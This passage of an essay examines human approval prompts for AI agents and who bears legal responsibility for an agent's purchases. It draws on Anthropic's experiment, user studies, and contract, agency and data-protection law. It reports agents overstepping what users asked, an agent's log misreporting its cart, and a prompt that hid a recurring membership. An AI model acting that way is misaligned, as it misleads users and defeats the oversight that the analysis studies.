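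That version did less well on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, letting 17% of them through. These actions were harder to judge than a plainly dangerous command because the agent was working on something the user had asked for. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to, sometimes because the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic warned that people who carefully check every action might be worse off with automated review.

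By August, Anthropic was using the experiment to justify making automated review the default. It had a commercial interest in the change, which lets agents work longer without interruption, so it would be worth having someone else repeat the experiment with dangerous commands that Anthropic didn't choose. Still, that interest gives little reason to doubt the count of 143, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for chance to explain.

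### Standing permissions and harm in real use

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain shell commands without an approval prompt. Some of these rules are very broad. A rule that allows any command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, which can do almost anything on the computer that the user can.

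In addition, 62% of users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions began in that mode. This makes the 97% approval rate a little more worrying, because if users have already allowed the routine commands, a larger share of the remaining prompts should deserve refusal.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model then graded each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a company's live database, for example, would score 7 out of 10 for severity. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that was at least this severe and that the user hadn't explicitly requested,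 compared with 2.4% of those with automated review.

This comparison is much weaker than the experiment, because flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, including 50 with serious harm, all of them flagged. If the safety systems flagged 794 manual sessions and 2,083 automated ones in total, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. This could happen if blocked attempts tend to get a session flagged. Users also chose their own modes, perhaps for different kinds of work. Still, the figures show that serious, unrequested harm sometimes gets past manual approval.

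### A game and a laboratory study

The closest thing to an independent replication is a browser game in which players approve or deny a programming agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, reports on about 40,000 plays of the game and 409,000 decisions. The average player approved a third of the threats, compared with 86.4% in Anthropic's experiment.

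About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players' task was to spot them. The results therefore show roughly how well people can check commands under time pressure when they expect trouble. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a session of otherwise ordinary work, which is closer to normal use.

Players did best with commands that were obviously destructive, missing 11.7% of them. They missed 35% of those that overstepped the agent's task, for example by reading a file of passwords. The most commonly missed threat was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored under that name. Nearly 65% of players approved it, although the agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script in the game sent data to an outside server.

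Players also blocked a harmless command to delete old build files 45% of the time. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. The game's author warns that it isn't an academic study and that the time pressure was artificial.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) report a more controlled study of a related task, checking an agent's finished work. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases, even though the instructions had warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

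Participants were usually confident in the code even when they had missed a defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. The time they spent was a better indicator of success than their confidence. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

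A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious defect, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but even one task without a defect may be enough for people to become less careful.

### What programmers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission decisions and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read them carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default (answers could overlap). A third said they had become less careful over time.

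One interviewee worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another still read each request before deciding, and called this exhausting. One person often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

About 77% of the practitioners said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Because attention is limited, this is sensible if people notice which requests are risky. But Anthropic's testers mostly failed to react to a command that was meant to be plainly dangerous, so intending to check risky requests may not be enough.

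The survey can't show how often people succeed, because it relies on what they remember and are willing to admit. People overstate how much of a contract they read, and they may do the same with prompts. Salerno and colleagues also recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, and these volunteers may have had stronger views about permissions than most programmers.

A larger survey found that many developers who carefully review an agent's code still often approve some of its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action this way. 64% often did so for at least one type. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote and 67% among the rest, but the difference was not statistically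 significant.

One possible reason is that people can inspect finished code, but to answer a prompt they have to predict what a command will do. Developers who looked at line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve several of the riskier actions without checking them.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it can't establish that hearing about problems makes people careless.

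Wu and colleagues don't count approval without close review as a mistake, because it can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions. That defence is weaker for reading passwords or other sensitive files, which about a fifth of the developers often approved without close review.

### Checking before and after the prompt

Some people who barely look at approval prompts supervise agents in other ways. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. A developer working on a copy of a project, with a backup, may reasonably approve nearly everything and inspect the changes at the end.

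Records of real use show that people do step in. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to make their logs public. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, often by correcting it or reporting that something had failed. These developers were early adopters and may have been unusually engaged.

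Supervision may also change with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic data in which new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. After about 750 sessions, users did so more than 40% of the time. They also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of its work steps, up from about 5%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong.

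This is another reason not to equate a high approval rate with carelessness. But later checks can replace a careful approval only if the user can still undo the action. A programmer can restore an old version of a file, but someone who finds a mistake in a non-refundable booking the next day may have no remedy.

### People outside software

There is much less evidence about ordinary consumers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. In one version, 34 participants had to approve or deny each of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven were overreach.

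These participants approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of those that overreached. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. About a third let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass, and slightly more let it read private messages. A fifth let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Some of those approvals may have been deliberate rather than inattentive, since a person can decide that an unrequested lounge pass is a good idea. No real money or messages were involved, and the prompts described each action in plain language, including any price. Participants also had many more chances to spot overreach than most users would in a normal day.

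In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology company used a browser agent for everyday tasks on the real web. The agent had to ask before taking irreversible actions, and participants could watch it work and read its log. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave the wrong answer, most often because the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Only half of the participants whose agent guessed the price noticed.

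In another task, a participant ordering food read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart, but the cart held only two. The participant had checked, but relied on the agent's own account of what it had done. A permission prompt can have the same weakness if the agent writes the description the user is supposed to judge.

### How much an approval reveals

One way to measure what an approval shows is to ask how much more often people approve safe actions than dangerous ones. This number is called the likelihood ratio. It can be used to update the odds that an action is safe:

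odds after approval = odds before approval × (approval rate for safe actions ÷ approval rate for dangerous actions).

Anthropic's figures give a rough estimate of how much an approval indicates that an action is safe. Users approve 97% of prompts in ordinary use, and testers approved 86.4% of dangerous ones. If nearly all the ordinary prompts were safe, a safe action is about 1.12 times as likely to be approved as a dangerous one. At that ratio, if 10% of proposed actions are dangerous, about 9% of approved actions are still dangerous.

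The 1.12 ratio isn't reliable for either group, because the 97% comes from people doing their own work and the 86.4% from paid testers with nothing at stake. If real users approved only half of dangerous commands, their ratio would be about 1.9. The testers' approval rate for safe prompts is missing, but this hardly matters, because even if they had approved every one, their ratio would have been 1 ÷ 0.864, or about 1.16. After 50 prompts, when they refused only about 5% of dangerous commands, it couldn't have been much above 1.05.

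Yan's figures come from the same people in the same setting, who approved 94.1% of necessary actions and 40.3% of unnecessary ones, a ratio of about 2.3. Of the 18 actions in the simulated day, 61% were necessary, compared with about 79% of the actions that participants approved. The approvals therefore carried some information about whether an action fitted the assigned task, which isn't the same as whether it was safe.

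An observer learns more from a refusal than from an approval. In Anthropic's mixed figures, people refuse 13.6% of dangerous prompts and 3% of ordinary ones, so a refusal multiplies the odds that a prompt is dangerous by about 4.5. A company that wants to learn from its users' decisions should therefore pay more attention to the prompts they refuse.

These ratios are averages, and individuals differ. Someone who approves everything has a ratio of 1, so their approval is no evidence of safety. In the travel case, the log contains 41 approvals and no refusals. A careful user could easily have approved the 40 harmless steps too, so we can't tell from those approvals whether this user was careful, though the speed of the last click is a better clue.

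Even a careful reader who didn't open the link would have been equally likely to approve prompt 41 with or without a hidden membership, so their approval would give no information about the membership.

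## Does the law attribute an agent's approved action to the user?

A quick click on "Approve" can have legal force even if it reveals almost nothing about the action behind it, because contract law judges agreement by outward conduct. In the travel case, though, the airline receives an order from the travel program, not the user's click. The user owes the airline money only if the law treats that order as the user's own act, a step lawyers call attribution.

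American law usually attributes the action to the user by treating the program as the user's tool. This approach is simple and mostly sensible, but it doesn't settle which terms the user accepted through the order, or who bears the loss if the program does something the user never wanted.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, called the principal, and under the principal's control. If a bakery sends an employee to buy a van, the purchase binds the bakery. The employee owes the bakery loyalty and care, and may have to compensate it if they go beyond its instructions.

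An AI agent can't be an agent in the legal sense. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a language model has no legal personality and can't consent to being anyone's agent. It also can't owe a duty of loyalty, so lawmakers would have to place that duty on someone else, such as the company that deploys the model. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

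Legislatures could make AI agents legal persons, as they did with companies. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin cites a Canadian commentator, Mortimer, who fears that companies would then use their software as a scapegoat.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's bad advice. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer that people could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada tried to avoid liability by treating the chatbot as legally distinct from the company and answerable for what it told customers, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website.

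The Singapore case *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020) is closer to a purchase by an AI agent because programs made the contracts. A technical problem cut off Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange from outside prices, so a program belonging to B2C2, a trading firm, used a preset price instead. Other traders' programs accepted it, and B2C2 gained bitcoin worth millions of dollars at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that human traders would have noticed the mistake.

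Singapore's highest court held that Quoine had no right to cancel the trades. The programs had no minds of their own and had done only what they were programmed to do, so the judges looked at what B2C2's programmer had known. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented, arguing that any reasonable trader who learned of the prices would have recognized a serious error.

The majority's method suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input, but it works poorly for an AI travel agent because the people who trained the model know nothing about the flight it will choose.

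### What the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act settles

In the United States, the main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program "used independently to initiate an action" or respond to electronic records, "in whole or in part, without review or action by an individual". Proskauer thinks AI agents arguably qualify. An approval step complicates this slightly, because an individual has reviewed the purchase, at least in form. But a program that searches, compares fares and fills in forms on its own still does part of the work without review.

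Section 14 allows programs to form contracts. In the version on the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* page, two programs can do so "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A program and a person can also form a contract, for example if the person freely does something they have reason to know will complete the transaction. That describes a shopper who presses "Buy" on a website. It fits prompt 41 less well, because there the user instructs their own software, which then deals with the airline's.

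So the user can't escape the booking just by proving that nobody examined it. But section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to other law, and UETA's drafters warned that they had not written a general contracting statute. The federal E-SIGN Act doesn't settle the matter either, since it recognizes a contract made through a program only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

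UETA's drafters wrote in their official comments that the intention to contract "flows from the programming and use of the machine". Proskauer points out that one party programs an AI tool and another uses it. Suppose a developer has a deal with a particular shop, and its agent buys a user headphones there for $30 more than they cost elsewhere. The user wanted headphones, but the choice of shop reflects the developer's intention.

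Section 10 lets people undo some mistakes. Suppose someone types 11 instead of 1 on a website that gives them no chance to correct the order. They can cancel if they tell the seller promptly after discovering the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods and haven't benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right by contract.

This right covers an error that an individual makes in dealing with *another person's* electronic agent, though Future of Privacy Forum treats it more broadly as a safeguard against errors by AI shopping agents. In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and the AI tool orders 101 two-packs. The user made no error, and the tool was acting for the user, not the seller. A judge would probably turn to the ordinary law of mistake, which protects a buyer less if the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake.

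Even where section 10 applies, a permission prompt can defeat the user's right to undo a mistaken transaction, because the right depends on whether the user had an opportunity to catch the error, even if they didn't use it. A prompt that people approve by reflex may therefore protect a seller about as well as one they read.

Section 10 also covers parties who agree to use a security procedure to detect errors in what they send each other. If only one party follows the procedure, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it too. Proskauer suggests that human confirmation of an AI agent's purchases could be such a procedure. A user who promised to check each order but clicked without looking would have trouble relying on this rule.

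### Judging software by its outward acts

The *Quoine* method fails if no programmer or user had any relevant thought about a transaction. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should hold them to objective standards, either by ascribing intentions to them from their behaviour or by asking whether that behaviour was reasonable. Responsibility then falls on the people and companies that use the programs. Otherwise, someone could reduce their legal duties by replacing a human assistant with a machine.

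This approach fits contract law's objective theory of assent. An airline that receives a complete order and a valid card number can't tell whether the customer compared fares or left everything to a program.

Without such a rule, users could also disown an agent's purchase whenever the price later fell. Suppose a program books a $480 flight. The user could keep the ticket if the fare rose to $600, but blame the program, disown the booking and buy again if it fell to $300. Airlines would have to charge everyone more to cover the losses, or refuse orders from software.

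Oliver, a commentator whom Gilbert + Tobin discuss, reaches a similar result by arguing instead that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is making an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. Gilbert + Tobin ask whether this gives the program a blank cheque. A user who has kept the right to approve each purchase clearly didn't mean to give one, but the seller usually can't see the user's settings.

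The law on accidental harm may give users a reason to supervise less. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that liability for harm an AI agent causes may depend on how much control the principal exercised, so an operator could escape liability by failing to control the agent. A user who approves every step could then be more exposed to liability than one who lets the agent run. An objective standard avoids this problem, because failing to supervise can itself be unreasonable.

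Users who are held to their programs' acts can object that they never saw the terms. The law firm FBT Gibbons observes that courts usually reject complaints about standard online terms partly because the customer had a chance to review them. That reason is much weaker if only the software visited the checkout page. The user therefore has a stronger argument than in an ordinary clickwrap case that the process was unfair, which is one half of an unconscionability claim. The terms themselves are no harsher, though, and FBT Gibbons expects courts to remain reluctant to strike them down wholesale.

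Ayres and Balkin's approach partly answers this, since a person who sends a friend to buy a ticket doesn't see the terms either. Sandra Maggi was in that position, and a federal judge still sent her to arbitration. But Maggi could have asked her friend what the website said, and the friend could have mentioned anything odd. A program will answer such questions or point out odd terms only if its developer designed it to. The comparison with a friend therefore justifies holding the user to the flight and its price better than to a clause that the program read but left out of its approval prompt.

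### Borrowing from agency law

Judges could apply agency law to software by analogy, because it has rules for people who exceed their instructions. The legal scholar Lauren Scholz proposes doing this by treating algorithms as "constructive agents" without making them legal persons. The useful rules concern actual authority, apparent authority and ratification.

A human agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. Software has no beliefs, so a judge would have to ask what a reasonable human assistant would have understood. An assistant whose employer answered "yes" to "Complete the booking for $480?" would book the flight and accept the airline's usual conditions, because nobody can buy a ticket without accepting some. But if they noticed a membership that renews automatically, they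 would ask again before signing up.

A human assistant might also ask again if the employer had said "yes" 41 times without looking up. The travel program's log shows much the same warning sign, because the last click came within a second. If judges took the analogy seriously, they might treat a very fast approval of an expensive action as weaker evidence of authority than a slow one.

Apparent authority depends on what the principal leads the other party to believe. If the bakery introduces its employee to a dealer as its van buyer but privately caps the price at $20,000, a purchase at $22,000 will probably bind the bakery. Similarly, a user who links an airline account and a stored card to a program gives the airline some reason to think the program may buy flights. Private instructions, such as "no subscriptions", don't change what the airline sees. A seller has less reason to assume that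 permission to buy one flight includes permission to join a membership scheme.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving agents verifiable credentials that record what their users have authorized, so that third parties would have less need to rely on appearances. If a credential permitted buying only flights, a seller that had read it could hardly claim to believe that the membership was authorized.

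A principal ratifies an unauthorized act by adopting it afterwards. If the employee bought the van without permission and the bakery starts making deliveries in it, the bakery has probably ratified the purchase. A click on prompt 41 can't ratify the booking, because it came before the booking. But programs often report what they have done, and a user may then press "OK" or use the result.

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a ratification doesn't bind someone who didn't know the material facts and was unaware of not knowing them. A membership that renews is surely material to a $480 purchase. A user who presses "OK" beneath "Your trip is booked!" without learning of the membership has therefore not ratified it. Routine approvals will often fail this test because users who approve without looking don't learn the material facts.

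An exception to the rule could apply to users who click through approvals out of habit. People may take on the risk of unknown facts if they go ahead without investigating when what they have seen would lead a reasonable person to investigate. Barnes makes a similar argument about customers who knowingly leave a form unread. The exception makes more sense if the report contained a specific warning, such as "includes one recurring charge". A seller could claim that anyone who presses "OK" without reading knows that they are missing something, but that seems too broad, since it would bind nearly every careless person and leave little of the knowledge requirement.

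A person also can't ratify only part of a transaction. If the program had booked the flight without permission, the user couldn't keep the seat and reject the fare's refund rule. They could more easily keep the seat and reject the membership if it was a separate contract with a separate seller. Even then, they would need to object once they knew about it. A user who sees the first renewal charge and keeps using the membership's discounts has probably ratified it.

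### Two model rules for unexpected acts

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. The Model Law takes effect only where a legislature enacts it. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality", much as UETA's drafters did.

Article 5 prevents anyone from challenging a contract solely because no person reviewed the system's actions. Australia has a similar rule in its Electronic Transactions Act. Article 7 attributes the system's action in whatever way the parties have agreed. Target's terms on purchases by AI agents might count as such an agreement. Without an agreement, Article 7 attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Judges can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings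 and who benefited.

An action can be attributed to the user even if they didn't know about the system's individual steps, and a surprising result doesn't by itself prevent attribution. But UNCITRAL's Article 7 only determines who an action is attributed to, and leaves the consequences, including liability, to other rules.

One of those rules is article 8, which countries may include or omit. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it stops the other party from relying on a system's action if the person behind the system could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the person didn't expect it.

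Gilbert + Tobin describe a man who persuaded an American car dealer's chatbot to accept an offer of one dollar for a new car. Both conditions seem to be met there, because the dealer couldn't have expected the chatbot to agree and the buyer must have known that. But article 8 doesn't help the user in another of Proskauer's examples, where an agent told to buy running shoes for under $100 pays £250. The shop sees an ordinary order at its normal price and has no reason to know about the limit.

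The first condition also becomes harder to meet as people learn how agents fail. In a study that Gilbert + Tobin cite, agents shopping for a phone substantially exceeded the user's maximum budget 10% of the time. A seller could argue that anyone who uses such an agent should expect some overspending. Under UNCITRAL's guide, judges should look at the particular action and its circumstances, which partly answers that argument. A user might reasonably expect an agent to overspend occasionally without expecting it to join a membership scheme.

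The European Law Institute, which drafts model rules, went further for consumers in the rules on AI assistants it adopted in April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). According to the institute's webinar summary, *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), article 22 limits attribution of the assistant's actions to the consumer if the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. The summary doesn't mention any requirement that the seller knew of the problem. If there is none, the user might not have to pay for the £250 shoes, even though the shop did nothing wrong.

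At the webinar, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether this was fair to sellers. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that some of the institute's provisions might go too far and discourage innovation. Their concern is strongest for a small shop that has already sent the shoes, and weaker for a seller that could easily ask the agent for its spending limit or that designed its checkout to add a subscription.

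Article 6 of the institute's rules requires suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to an assistant's decisions, or opt out altogether. Sellers will probably argue that a purchase can't be unexpected if the consumer confirmed it. That is a good argument for anything the confirmation showed, such as a price of £250, but it shouldn't extend to a charge the confirmation didn't mention.

Neither text defines an unexpected act precisely, and lawyers haven't agreed on a definition. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers businesses three definitions: an action is unexpected if it falls outside the purposes stated in the contract, if the parties couldn't reasonably expect it, or if it departs from the user's settings. The purchase of the £250 shoes clearly fits only the last. Under one version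 of the draft terms, a business must object promptly to an unexpected action or remain bound by it, so it would need to check its agent's purchases after they are made as well as before.

For now, consumers in the European Union can't rely on either set of rules unless their national law has similar ones. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch (2026) finds that EU consumer law offers little specific guidance on how to divide losses from an agent's unexpected acts among the consumer, the agent's provider and the seller.

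### Amazon v. Perplexity

An American appeals court has considered who acts when a person uses an AI shopping agent, though the case wasn't about contract formation. Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent, broke Amazon's terms of service and continued after several demands to stop.

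In March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts, but the appeal kept the order from taking effect. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought it made no difference whether customers had given the assistant permission, because Amazon hadn't.

The Ninth Circuit threw out the order on August 4, 2026. *Who's Really at the Keyboard* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court considered the assistant "a tool, not a person" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against unauthorized access to computers. The court treated the customer, not Perplexity, as the one who accessed Amazon's site, partly because of how the assistant worked. It sent information about the screen from the customer's device to Perplexity, which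 sent instructions back. Perplexity's servers didn't connect directly to Amazon's, so a court might rule differently on an agent that runs entirely on its maker's servers.

The court treated Amazon's claim under a similar California law in much the same way, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. The court did not rule out contract or other claims, and it returned the case to the lower court.

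The ruling concerned computer-access law and did not decide when an agent's click forms a contract. The court treated the agent as a tool, much as UETA does, which makes it somewhat easier to attribute an agent's orders to the user. But accessing a shop's website isn't the same as agreeing to its terms. ZwillGen (2026) reports that the court found "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for AI agents. Lawyers therefore still have to argue from older cases about whether terms that only an agent saw bind its user.

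### Which act accepted which terms?

FBT Gibbons recommends asking which terms someone accepted, how and when they accepted them, and how much discretion the agent had. In the travel case, the user accepted the program's terms, described a trip and clicked "Approve" on prompt 41. The program then submitted an order to the airline.

The user formed a contract with the program's maker by accepting its terms. That acceptance is unlikely to count as agreement to the fare rules or the membership, because nobody had chosen a flight yet and the user had no notice of either. The user told the program to go ahead by clicking on prompt 41. The order is the most likely to count as agreement with the airline, since it is the only one of these acts that the airline saw.

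Suppose the airline's checkout page displayed a box beside the words "I agree to the Fare Rules and Membership Terms" in large type, and the program ticked it. If the program is only a tool, then legally the user ticked the box. The notice was clear and the act was unambiguous, so the usual test for online terms favours enforcing both sets of terms. Yet if the user had booked in person on a page that looked like prompt 41, a court following the Ninth Circuit would probably have enforced neither. The user may therefore be worse off with the agent, because the airline's notice was clear but the program relayed it poorly.

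Judges could avoid this result by refusing to treat notice to the program as notice to the user. Notice is meant to give someone a chance to refuse, and the user had no such chance on the checkout page. But an airline with a clear page would then be unable to enforce its terms because another company wrote a bad prompt. Applying agency law by analogy would be a better compromise, since it would hold the user to the ordinary conditions of the purchase they approved but release them from an added commitment they didn't approve. The table gives the likely results if the program ticked the box.

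| Approach | The $480 flight | The non-refundable fare | The membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program is only a tool | Binds the user | Probably binds the user | Probably binds the user, unless a court finds it unconscionable |
| Agency law by analogy | Binds the user | Probably binds the user as an ordinary condition | Probably doesn't bind the user without ratification |
| Article 8 of the UN model law | Binds the user | Probably binds the user | Doesn't bind the user if the seller should have known that they didn't expect it |
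| Article 22 of the European model rules | Binds the user | Probably binds the user | Probably doesn't bind the user |

All four approaches bind the user to the flight, but they differ on the membership. Under article 8, the outcome would depend largely on what the seller knew about its customers. A seller that had received hundreds of complaints from people whose agents had enrolled them could hardly claim it believed the next customer expected to be enrolled.

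If the membership does bind the user, they might try to recover the fees from the program's maker because the prompt didn't mention the membership. The UN model law leaves such claims to other law. The maker's terms may be a bigger obstacle. Proskauer found that the makers of early AI devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what their products did and required users to cover claims against the company.

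A detailed log would strengthen the user's case against the maker. FBT Gibbons advises companies to record separately what the user instructed, what the system inferred, what the seller presented and what the agent accepted. In the travel case, such a log would show that the program had the membership terms when it wrote a prompt that left them out.

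## Where does the law ask for more than a click?

Contract law lets a seller rely on a customer's click partly because the seller can't see what the customer is thinking. Other laws protect people's privacy, bodies and bank accounts, and a click that forms a contract may not satisfy them. These laws also differ in who has to prove that an approval was good enough, which matters a lot if the only evidence is a line in a log.

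### Consent to the use of personal data

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the EU's main privacy law. A company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data, one of which is the person's consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The European Data Protection Board's summary *Consent under GDPR* (2026) treats consent that lacks any one of these four qualities as invalid.

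Consent is freely given only if people can refuse without suffering for it. If a photo-editing app won't work until users agree to location tracking for advertising, their consent isn't freely given. Consent is specific if people can accept one purpose and refuse another. For consent to be informed, the company must first explain who it is, what data it wants and why, and that people can withdraw their consent later. Unambiguous consent requires a clear action, so scrolling down a page doesn't count.

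The leading case on that last requirement concerns a lottery run in 2013 by Planet49, a German online gaming company. Entrants saw two boxes. To enter, they had to tick at least the first, which allowed sponsors to contact them. Planet49 had already ticked the second, which allowed cookies that tracked their browsing for advertising. A consumer federation sued, but a Frankfurt appeal court rejected its objection to the second box, finding that users would realize they could untick it and that the text was clear enough. An American judge might reason similarly about a contract.

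In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, held that a pre-ticked box on an online lottery's entry page was not valid consent to cookies. Someone who leaves the tick in place may never have noticed the box, so the tick doesn't show whether they agreed. Pressing the button to enter the lottery didn't count as consent to the cookies either, because consent must relate specifically to the use of data. The company also had to tell people how long the cookies would last and whether third parties could access them.

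The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) apply the same idea to terms of service. A company can't obtain consent through the same action that accepts a contract. A line such as "By clicking Complete booking, you agree to the Fare Rules" may therefore bind a customer to the fare rules, but the click can't also count as consent to tracking. If the purpose of the data use appears only behind a link, the company will struggle to prove that consent was informed unless it can show the person opened the link.

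The company must prove it obtained consent. If it can't, and has no other legal ground, its use of the data is unlawful. It then risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and people who suffered damage can claim compensation.

These rules are stricter than contract law, but they don't require people to read what they agree to. A person who ticks a clearly worded box without reading it has probably given valid consent. The EDPB acknowledges that people receive so many requests that they stop reading them, and it holds companies responsible for fixing this. The experiments on cookie notices suggest that many companies have instead designed their notices to get people to agree.

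### The proposal to change cookie consent

The European Commission proposed a solution in November 2025, in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. People would have stored their consent choices once, for example in their browser, and websites would have had to respect them. The Brussels think tank Bruegel criticized an exemption that would have let media companies keep using ordinary consent banners.

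The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped the browser signal in June 2026. PPC Land, a marketing news site, attributes the decision to industry lobbying in which Google played a central role. The Council then agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that websites would no longer need consent for six purposes, including measuring ads matched only to the page a person is reading. Websites would have to wait at least four months after a refusal before asking again.

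The Council's position has no legal force by itself. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. The Council's version would remove some needless banners and stop websites from wearing people down with repeated requests. But people would still have to answer the remaining requests one website at a time.

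Germany has gone further on its own. In November 2025 its data protection commissioner approved a service that lets users set their preferences once and apply them across websites, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information recognised first service*. Websites don't have to take part, which limits the service's usefulness.

### Could an agent consent to cookies?

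Suppose the travel program encounters a cookie notice on the airline's website and clicks "Accept all" to get past it. *AI-driven Personalized Privacy Assistants* (2025), a review of research on such tools, argues that consent can't be fully automated, because silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count as consent. *The Privacy Guardian Agent* (2026) similarly argues that an agent should help its user decide, and that the user should set the agent's preferences and review high-stakes choices.

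This seems right for the travel program, whose user never expressed any wish about the airline's cookies. But an agent could communicate a decision that its user had actually made. The EDPB accepts in principle that people could consent through browser settings, if the settings separate the purposes and name the companies. A user who tells an agent to accept audience measurement from one named newspaper comes close to meeting those conditions, while a user who says "accept whatever you need to" names neither a purpose nor a company.

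Refusing is much simpler, because a website that needs consent has no permission until someone consents. An agent can therefore click "Reject all" on every site under a general instruction, or even without any instruction.

The airline may be unable to tell the program's click from a person's. Contract law would let it rely on appearances, but the GDPR requires it to prove that a person consented.

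Some bookings require explicit consent, which needs an express statement such as a completed form or an email. The EDPB gives the example of an airline that asks a disabled passenger for explicit consent to use the health information it needs to arrange help for her. A user who approves "Complete booking, $480" hasn't made any statement about health data.

### A signature on a consent form

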